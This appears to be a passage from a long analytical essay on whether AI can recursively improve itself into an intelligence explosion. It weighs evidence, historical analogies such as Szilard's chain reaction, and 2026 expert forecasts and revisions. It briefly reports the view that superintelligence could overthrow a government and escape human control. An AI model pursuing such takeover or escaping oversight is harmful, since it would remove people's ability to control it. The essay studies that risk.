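This excuse gets weaker with time. Suppose that, if the process is possible, there is a 10% chance of a public example in each year that agents can do research. After two years without one, q is 81%, and an initial 50% belief that the process is possible falls to 45%. It would fall to 26% after ten years and 11% after 20. The 10% is a guess, but anyone who believes the process is possible should be able to give their own estimate.

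Yudkowsky had another reason to expect little evidence in advance. In his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he predicted that an AI using its ideas to improve itself would follow a curve that was either flat or explosive, depending on whether the feedback passed a threshold. This prediction fits the last two years badly, because AI has sped up AI research by a moderate and growing amount. However, he was describing an AI that improves itself, and today's feedback still depends on human researchers.

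An example might also exist without the public knowing. *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, a post from January 2026, points out that companies racing each other may not disclose their progress and transparency laws mostly don't require them to. An outsider should therefore use a higher q than someone inside a laboratory.

Finally, the first full example might come too late to warn people who won't believe in self-made superintelligence until they see it. Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that even scientists in the relevant field often think a technology is decades away when it is five years away. A MetaFilter reader objected that people had been saying AI was ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. Both are right about the history, so neither pattern is much evidence about q.

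### Could anything count against the claim?

These reasons make sceptics suspicious. If believers expect no examples now and will still expect none next year, no evidence seems able to count against the claim. A post on the economics site Econlib raises the basic objection to imagining a person who keeps making himself smarter: "Observation is a better way to learn about the world than imagination."

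A commenter on the January 2026 post defends a version of the claim that is especially hard to test. On this view, an explosion depends on some mental ability that humans can hardly increase but AI systems could, such as finding good designs with far fewer experiments. We could then learn nothing about an explosion from measuring the returns to human research, just as nobody could have learned how fast COVID-19 would spread by counting the years without it before 2019. If one generation of AI fails to take off, its abilities were not enough, but the next generation's might be. The commenter accepts that each failure should lower the probability of an explosion, but expects it to fall slowly.

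The post's author replies that early AI researchers will probably work much like a very large human staff, especially while people manage them. If the returns to that kind of work are too low, the self-improvement process is less likely to start. This is a good answer to anyone who expects an explosion soon after AI automates research. The commenter's version is still tenable, but only without any prediction about when the explosion would happen.

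Probability theory also rules out counting only the favourable evidence. Suppose someone thought METR was equally likely to find or not find a large speed-up at Anthropic. If finding one would raise their belief in self-sustaining acceleration from 50% to 60%, not finding one would have to lower it to 40%. A result should raise their belief only if a different result could have lowered it.

Sceptics have to follow the same rule. If they say that AI speeding up AI research is irrelevant because people are still involved, they should not treat a failure to speed it up as strong evidence for their view. They should also say in advance how much human help they would accept in a demonstration. Otherwise, they can dismiss any new result by pointing to whatever people still do.

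### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the choice of evidence

Without an example to study, people have to reason from something else. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated what to use instead, on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, in late 2008 and in person in June 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* collects their posts. Both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and would be extremely important. They disagreed most about whether a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

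Hanson preferred the "outside view", which predicts a new case from the record of similar ones. He looked for earlier times when growth suddenly became much faster. Yudkowsky's post on the outside view gives Hanson's figures.

| What grew | When it began | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years |
| Population of human hunters | 2 million BC | 230,000 years |
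| Farmers | 4700 BC | 860 years |
| The industrial economy | About 1730 | 58 years at first, about 15 now |

Growth became roughly 150, 270 and 60 times faster at the three transitions. Another jump in that range would cut the economy's doubling time from 15 years to somewhere between three weeks and three months. Hanson estimated a new doubling time of between a week and a month. His outside view therefore allows for extremely fast growth without an earlier example. But on this view, one machine is unlikely to get far ahead of everyone else, because farming and industry spread from place to place and many people shared the gains. Hanson put the chance that the series would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half.

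Yudkowsky accepted that the outside view works for repeated tasks. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, as they had with earlier assignments. Their records therefore predicted the result much better than their plans did. But those assignments were much alike, whereas farming and a self-improving AI have so little in common that the choice of comparison nearly determines the answer. Yudkowsky called this problem "reference class tennis".

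| Who chose the comparison | Similar cases | What they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| taw, a pseudonymous blogger | Past beliefs that a new world was coming | Nothing will happen |
| Hanson | The rise of brains, humans, farming and industry | The whole economy will grow much faster |
| Yudkowsky, if he had to choose | The origin of life and the start of human design | A break so large that past trends are no guide |

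Yudkowsky preferred to reason from causes. One can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people, but a chemist who understood how the poison affects nerves and muscles could predict this without having seen it happen. In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky (2008) applied this reasoning to Moore's law, which depended on human engineers thinking at human speed. He argued that if minds that ran a million times faster did the work, progress ought to speed up, whatever the old trend was.

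Hanson replied that every prediction relies on simplified ideas about which features matter. For example, a hammer's weight matters when someone carries it, and its colour matters when someone hangs it on a wall. Thousands of researchers had spent several decades testing the ideas used in the economics of growth. Yudkowsky mostly relied on ideas he had developed himself, which few other people had tried.

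Yudkowsky is right that three very different transitions are too few to settle the matter. It would be very odd if engineers who worked a million times faster made no difference. But he said that his method supports only loose conclusions, such as "things should speed up here". These are not precise enough to show whether the growth exponent is above or below 1, so we would need to measure it.

Their record on smaller questions gives some idea of how well each method works. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review, judged that Hanson had probably done slightly better. Yudkowsky was right to dismiss Lenat's Cyc project, which Hanson had thought promising, and to expect AI before computer copies of human brains. Hanson was right that AI designs would become more alike, so that an improvement to one would help the others. He also put more weight on computing power than Yudkowsky, who had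 guessed that a 2008 desktop computer could run a mind about as smart as a human's.

The reviewer found it painful to extract clear predictions from 700 pages, and readers disputed several of the scores. The review also came too early to judge whether AI can improve itself far beyond us. Hanson's method has produced at least one large error since the debate. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he later thought AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several, which looks far too long given today's systems.

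### Precedents that worked, and some that didn't

Both sides also cite cases from history, most often evolution. Evolution had no intelligence and still produced the human brain, which answers the objection that nothing can create something more intelligent than itself. Evolution is weaker evidence for a fast chain of improvements, because it took more than half a billion years to get from the first animal brains to ours, and no brain along the way designed the next.

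Yudkowsky's most extreme example is the first molecule that copied itself. For about nine billion years, he wrote, nothing much happened in the universe, and an observer who relied on past cases would not have foreseen life. The example shows that unprecedented events happen, but not how often, because nobody would exist to consider it if life had never begun.

Birds are a better precedent for people who want an existence proof. In 1850, birds already showed that an object heavier than air could fly, but they were a poor guide to building an aeroplane. In *Failure by Analogy*, Yudkowsky points out that machines with flapping wings failed, and that the Wright brothers worked out that their plane would fly by considering how its wings would push air downwards. The human brain is a similar precedent for a machine as intelligent as a person, but there is no such precedent for a machine that redesigns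 itself until it far exceeds us.

The nuclear chain reaction is a closer comparison, because nobody had seen one when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of it. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalled reading in September 1933 that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, had called talk of atomic energy on an industrial scale "moonshine". Soon afterwards, Szilard realised that if an atom released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough lump of the material could sustain a chain reaction.

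Szilard did not know which element would do this. He suspected beryllium, partly because physicists were using an incorrect figure for the mass of helium, but he was wrong. He wanted to hire someone to test all 92 elements, but other physicists had no enthusiasm for the idea. In early 1939 he heard that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. He and Enrico Fermi then began experiments at Columbia University. Their work led to the first self-sustaining chain reaction, in Chicago on December 2, 1942.

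For most of those nine years, the lack of a demonstration was very weak evidence. Hardly anyone was looking, and nobody knew that uranium could split, so q was close to 1. This is the best historical case for taking an undemonstrated process seriously, but Szilard had more than a good argument. He had identified a condition that physicists could test in one material after another: each split atom had to release, on average, more than 1 neutron that went on to split another atom. The returns to research play a similar role in the argument about AI, but estimates of those returns run from well below 1 to well above it, and the returns may change as AI improves.

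Szilard's general idea was right, but his first application of it, using beryllium, could never have worked. Many other technologies had intelligent supporters and came to little. Hanson mentions steam-powered cars, mail sent through pneumatic tubes, and the memex, a desk-sized machine for storing and linking documents that was never built. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

People remember Szilard because he turned out to be right, so his case makes undemonstrated ideas look more reliable than they are. To estimate their reliability fairly, we would need a list of all the ideas that once had equally good arguments behind them. If 20 ideas had been as convincing as Szilard's in 1933 and two of them had worked, it would have been reasonable to give each about a 10% chance at the time. In 2008, Yudkowsky wondered how well reasoning from causes had done in the past when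 it conflicted with simple trends, but he had trouble thinking of a case. Without such a record, neither side can use history to set the starting probability.

### Believing it and preparing for it

Szilard and Fermi also disagreed about what to do before anyone knew whether a chain reaction would work. Byers (2002), in *Fermi and Szilard*, quotes Szilard's account. Fermi thought the "conservative thing" was to play down the possibility. Szilard thought it was to assume that the reaction would work and take precautions. Fermi used the word as a scientist would, to mean not claiming too much, while Szilard used it as an engineer would, to mean leaving a margin of safety.

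Fermi could reasonably think that a nuclear chain reaction would probably not work and still agree to keep the research secret, because the two decisions needed different amounts of evidence. According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an article on the website of Yudkowsky's co-written book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Fermi's first response to the idea was "Nuts!" When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said that it was a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Rabi answered that 10% was not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Fermi opposed secrecy at first, but Szilard got his way, and the uranium results stayed unpublished until after the war.

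Whether the disagreement about q affects what people should do depends on how bad the harm is compared with the drawbacks of preventing it. Suppose a precaution would prevent a harm ten times as bad as the precaution's drawbacks. It is worth taking if the chance of the harm is above 10%. If the harm would follow whenever runaway self-improvement is possible, both people in the earlier example should take the precaution, since one believes the chance is 44% and the other 17%. If the harm is only four times as bad as the drawbacks, the chance has to exceed 25%, so only the first person should take it.

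Sceptics and believers can therefore often agree on precautions that require little sacrifice, such as measuring how much AI speeds up research, but they are more likely to disagree about ones that require a lot, such as stopping development. The rule is no help to somebody who can imagine a disaster but can't give any reason to think it likely. If the imagined harm is large enough, even a one-in-a-billion chance would seem to justify almost any sacrifice, and the same reasoning would support precautions against the opposite danger.

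In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) makes a similar distinction, although he thinks the sceptics are wrong. He calls dismissing the risks of existing AI systems "denial". For future superintelligent systems he accepts the milder word "skepticism", because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test a system that does not exist. He still thinks it prudent to prepare for the worst case. In 2009, a panel of experts convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence expressed overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion. That view was defensible at the time, but it could not by itself show that preparing was a waste of effort.

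People may also wait for proof because they don't want to look foolish. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* describes a 1968 experiment in which smoke began to fill a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but only 10% reacted when two actors in the room pretended not to care. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave, and he expected no equivalent for AI. Anthropic's threshold for a doubling in the pace of progress may turn out to work somewhat like a fire alarm, provided that other people accept the company's word on whether it has crossed the threshold.

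### What would change people's minds?

An existence proof would settle the question, but weaker evidence could narrow the disagreement much sooner. The most useful experiments would separate the effects of more research labour and more compute, which have nearly always grown together. A laboratory could give randomly chosen researchers more computing power than others and compare how much each group improves the software. If the groups with little compute did almost as well, a large AI workforce on fixed hardware might make rapid progress.

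Researchers could also test new methods in small, medium and large models to find out how often results from small models hold in larger ones. Another experiment could keep the algorithms fixed and change only the training data. If better data explained most of the recent progress in software, AI systems might need to find or make better data, and not only better algorithms, to keep that progress going.

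These experiments would be expensive. Testing a method at the largest scale takes as much compute as training one of the best models, so only a few companies could do it. The results might also stop applying once AI systems worked very differently from human researchers.

The January 2026 post lists observations that would make its author more confident in a fast takeoff driven by software alone, and how strong each would be as evidence. The table's last column adds the status of each late that year.

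| Observation | Strength as evidence | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress keeps speeding up after chip supplies get close to their limit | Strong | Not yet tested. Anthropic was still adding compute while METR studied it |
| A good randomised trial shows that extra research labour brings compounding gains | Strong | No such trial. METR's trial timed individual developers |
| Groups with little compute keep making large contributions | Strong | Unclear. METR found no clear speed-up in public records of algorithms |
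| Methods from small experiments also work in large models | Strong | Mixed. Karpathy's agent's changes worked in a model twice as deep, but many other ideas have failed at scale |
| Laboratories make up for less compute with more talent | Medium | The post gives Anthropic as a recent example |
| Productivity measured inside AI companies grows exponentially | Weak | Reports from Anthropic's staff rose from about fourfold to twelvefold, but these are self-assessments |

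Most of the striking news of 2026 belongs in the last row. The post treats faster coding as a weak sign because, once AI has automated coding, progress will probably depend on how well AI chooses which research to do. METR's finding of a doubled pace is better evidence than staff reports, but it does not show what would happen if compute stopped growing, as the strongest tests on the list would.

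The author expects some evidence within a year and reasonably decisive evidence by 2030. The list covers only observations that would favour a fast takeoff, but the opposite of several of them would count against one. If chip supplies levelled off and progress slowed to its old pace even though AI was doing most of the research, that would be strong evidence against self-sustaining acceleration. So would a series of trials in which ten times as many AI researchers on the same hardware found hardly any more improvements. Believers who expect acceleration under those conditions can say so now, and give the probability that no evidence of it would appear by 2030 even if they were right. Anyone who started at 50% and put that probability at 20% would have to lower their belief to 17% if no evidence had appeared by then.

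## What do researchers and forecasters expect?

The evidence so far leaves a lot to judgement, so people often ask AI researchers and professional forecasters for a probability or a date. The dates they give range from 2027 to the second half of the century.

### What AI researchers said in interviews

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to, nine were at universities, three were elsewhere in industry and two were at nonprofits. The interviewer defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people.

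| View | Number of interviews |
|---|---|
| Automating AI research is one of the most severe and urgent AI risks | 20 |
| AI will get very good at coding first, then gradually take over research | 17 |
| Technical limits are a reason to doubt explosive growth | 16 |
| Having good research ideas is a separate skill from carrying them out | 15 |
| Compute could hold automated research back | 11 |
| AI systems could not achieve recursive self-improvement at all | 2 |

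Of the 25, 20 ranked automated research among the top risks and 16 expressed doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 must have done both. People can worry about something they think is fairly unlikely, as Rabi told Fermi.

Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvement. Academics were more divided, and several thought automating research would take conceptual breakthroughs. There were exceptions, including a professor who saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. All the company researchers said their colleagues regularly discussed the subject, but one PhD student doubted that most AI researchers thought about it.

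The participants offered several explanations for this split. Company staff had watched models overcome one supposed limit after another. But people who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, and the companies need to impress investors. Academics remembered decades of broken promises about AI, and one said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

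The study is more useful for the reasons people gave than for the figure of 20 out of 25, which is not an estimate of what AI researchers in general think. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 14% agreed to take part. They found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Someone who thought the subject silly would probably have ignored the invitation.

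Five participants said that an existence proof of autonomous research would be an important milestone, but they meant something more modest than a chain of ever better successors. One would accept a system that trained a medium-sized language model with very little human help, even if it did so unreliably. The public might not hear about such a system. Of the 20 people with a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of such research to themselves, and only a fifth expected a public release.

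### Forecasts of 2027 and of 2050

The earliest prominent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. On November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. A large panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry gave a much later date in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The panel also includes superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments.

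| Milestone | Definition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher (AI Futures Project) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (AI Futures Project) | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Artificial general intelligence (Forecasting Research Institute) | A system on sale outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour | 80% before 2100. If it happens, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters |

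The 2050 date assumes that the milestone arrives this century. On that assumption, the experts give it a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by the 80% chance that it arrives this century gives overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60%, so the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057.

Lifland and colleagues tried several methods, which give dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. One extends the recent trend in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, and gives July or September 2027. Another extends the productivity gains that staff report and gives mid-2028. The group's full model gives the February 2027 date when restricted to runs in which AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026, the figure that METR's findings at Anthropic imply.

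Most of these methods use data about a single company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. METR also said that an overall speed-up of 1.3 times would not be surprising. If that were right and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2, and much of the reason for the new forecast would disappear. The group published quickly because it thought the subject was urgent, and it warned that its modelling might contain errors.

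### Why are the dates so far apart?

Part of the gap exists because the forecasts are about different milestones. An AI that could do all of Anthropic's research might be very bad at running a hospital, so it could arrive long before the panel's milestone. But that does not explain the forecast for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which has to beat the best experts, not just 90th-percentile professionals. The AI Futures Project gives this harder milestone a 35–65% chance before 2028, while the panel's experts give the easier one about 20% by 2039.

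The panel's question also requires that the system be on sale at a reasonable price and that more than half the panel agree that it qualifies. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down much, whereas the panel had to allow for regulation and other obstacles. These differences could easily add several years, but they seem unlikely to add decades.

New evidence explains even less of the difference between forecasts. The panel answered between April 20 and May 11, 2026, and in August Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Both forecasts came before the Navier–Stokes proof and METR's report, which might lead the panel's members to give earlier dates now.

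Most of the remaining gap probably comes from who answered and what they think happens after AI automates research. The AI Futures Project's forecast comes from six people, who expect automated research to speed up further research a great deal. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that most people who are relaxed about AI risk expect automated science to speed up research only modestly, or just to maintain its old pace. Someone with that view could accept that AI will replace AI researchers in 2027 and still expect AI to need decades to master every office job.

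The panel's members also disagree widely with each other, and a median of 2050 doesn't show that disagreement or how uncertain each member is. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that across all the panel's questions, about half the variation in expert forecasts came from differences between people and the other half from each person's own uncertainty.

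### Who changed their minds?

METR's report prompted several well-known people to revise their expectations. Paul Christiano, who has led safety work at OpenAI and at the US AI Safety Institute, now sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026). He argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that people would have very little chance of matching or controlling. He wants the laboratories to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their model weights and research secrets from theft.

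The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel had spent a year and a half arguing that AI models are less useful than they seem because they lack basic abilities to learn, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) he says he expects superintelligence by 2030. He still thinks it is "totally wrong" to suppose that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. His forecast depends on how AI affects AI research, so readers who object that they see nothing like this in their own daily work with AI have not really answered it.

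These changes of mind are not independent. The mathematician Olle Häggström was already shortening his timelines in response to recent events, and he writes in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) that Christiano's interview pushed him further. If METR influenced Christiano and Christiano influenced Häggström, treating the three as independent sources would count some of the same evidence more than once.

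Others changed their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks many people are now correcting for not having taken the companies' earlier statements seriously, and worries that some are overcorrecting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default outcome.

Ege Erdil, who worked on Epoch AI's estimates of research returns, is the most useful sceptic because he gives numbers. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports his debate with Kokotajlo on whether an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gives this about a 20% chance and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. For 2027, Erdil predicts AI that can beat any game on the video-game store Steam, and robots that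 fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they do not assume that such automation leads to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first test of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. They plan to repeat the test with newer models.

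They also doubt that AI would transform society as fast as it improved. AI might discover drugs much faster, for example, but clinical trials would still take years unless people found safe ways to shorten them. This is a good argument about how soon patients would benefit, but it has less bearing on whether software can improve itself inside a laboratory, because the laboratory does not need a regulator's approval for each new training method.

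### What does the disagreement come down to?

Believers and sceptics accept most of the same facts about today's models but disagree about whether progress on checkable tasks will carry over to open-ended ones. *The five most important debates in AI right now* (Lee and Thompson, 2026) lists four conditions for recursive self-improvement to be near. One is that AI would have to make this step, going from fixing a particular bug to working out, without an engineer's help, why a messy upgrade failed. The forecasts for 2027 mostly extend trends from work that is fairly easy to measure, so if the chasm that Kapoor and colleagues describe is real and growing, the forecast dates are too early.

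Even within the interview study, people disagreed about compute shortages. Some saw them as an engineering problem and others as a possible barrier to explosive growth. Published estimates of how well extra researchers can make up for missing experiments are too uncertain to show who is right. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expected growth in training compute and the human workforce to slow, which would delay progress unless automation made up for it.

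The hardest question is whether AI can learn research judgement. One company researcher in the interview study thought that once a model could judge its own answers, the shortage of human time would stop limiting progress. A PhD student was doubtful, because most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell the two apart, and models tend to learn what is typical in their data.

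The AI Futures Project's earliest date depends heavily on this question. In the middle of the range of runs behind that date, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. That is an inference from the speed of progress at Anthropic, and AI has done worse in direct tests. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, and reviewers rejected the papers in Kapoor and colleagues' study. Internal models may be better than the ones outsiders can test, but I would want evidence of that before relying on a date of February 2027.

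In the interviews, a researcher at a large technology company suggested testing how well models evaluate research ideas in a field whose papers they had not trained on. The researcher would take an intelligence explosion more seriously if models improved rapidly at this.

### How much is expert opinion worth here?

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. AI solved one in less than two years. In late 2025, the median expert surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* expected AI to reach 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030.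 GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed.

People who expected very fast progress have made mistakes too. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and later revised that figure to about 75%. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt recalled reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025. Such progress might have meant a METR time horizon of eight hours by August, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours.

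Forecasts from the AI Futures Project have also shifted, first later and then earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's previous model had. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his own median for that milestone up from late 2029 to mid-2028 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Forecasters should update on new evidence, but revisions this large within a few months suggest that the next could also be large, in either direction.

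According to Todd, company leaders have been the most accurate group lately, and only slightly too optimistic. Their record makes it harder to dismiss them as salesmen, though they have a great deal of money at stake. Conitzer thinks scepticism is healthy when companies are about to sell shares at very high valuations, but wonders whether any company would advertise by warning how much damage its product could do. Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board, and the pause he wants would probably hurt the company's business.

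Even forecasters who predicted benchmarks and revenue well have no record of predicting intelligence explosions, because none has happened. Todd's comparison also covers only 18 months, during which progress sped up, so it favours people who expected fast progress.

If 2029 arrives without an intelligence explosion, that would be only weak evidence for Erdil's view over Kokotajlo's. Erdil gave that outcome an 80% chance and Kokotajlo a little under 50%, so it would favour Erdil's view by a factor of only about 1.6. Kokotajlo could reasonably say that he had been unlucky with the date.
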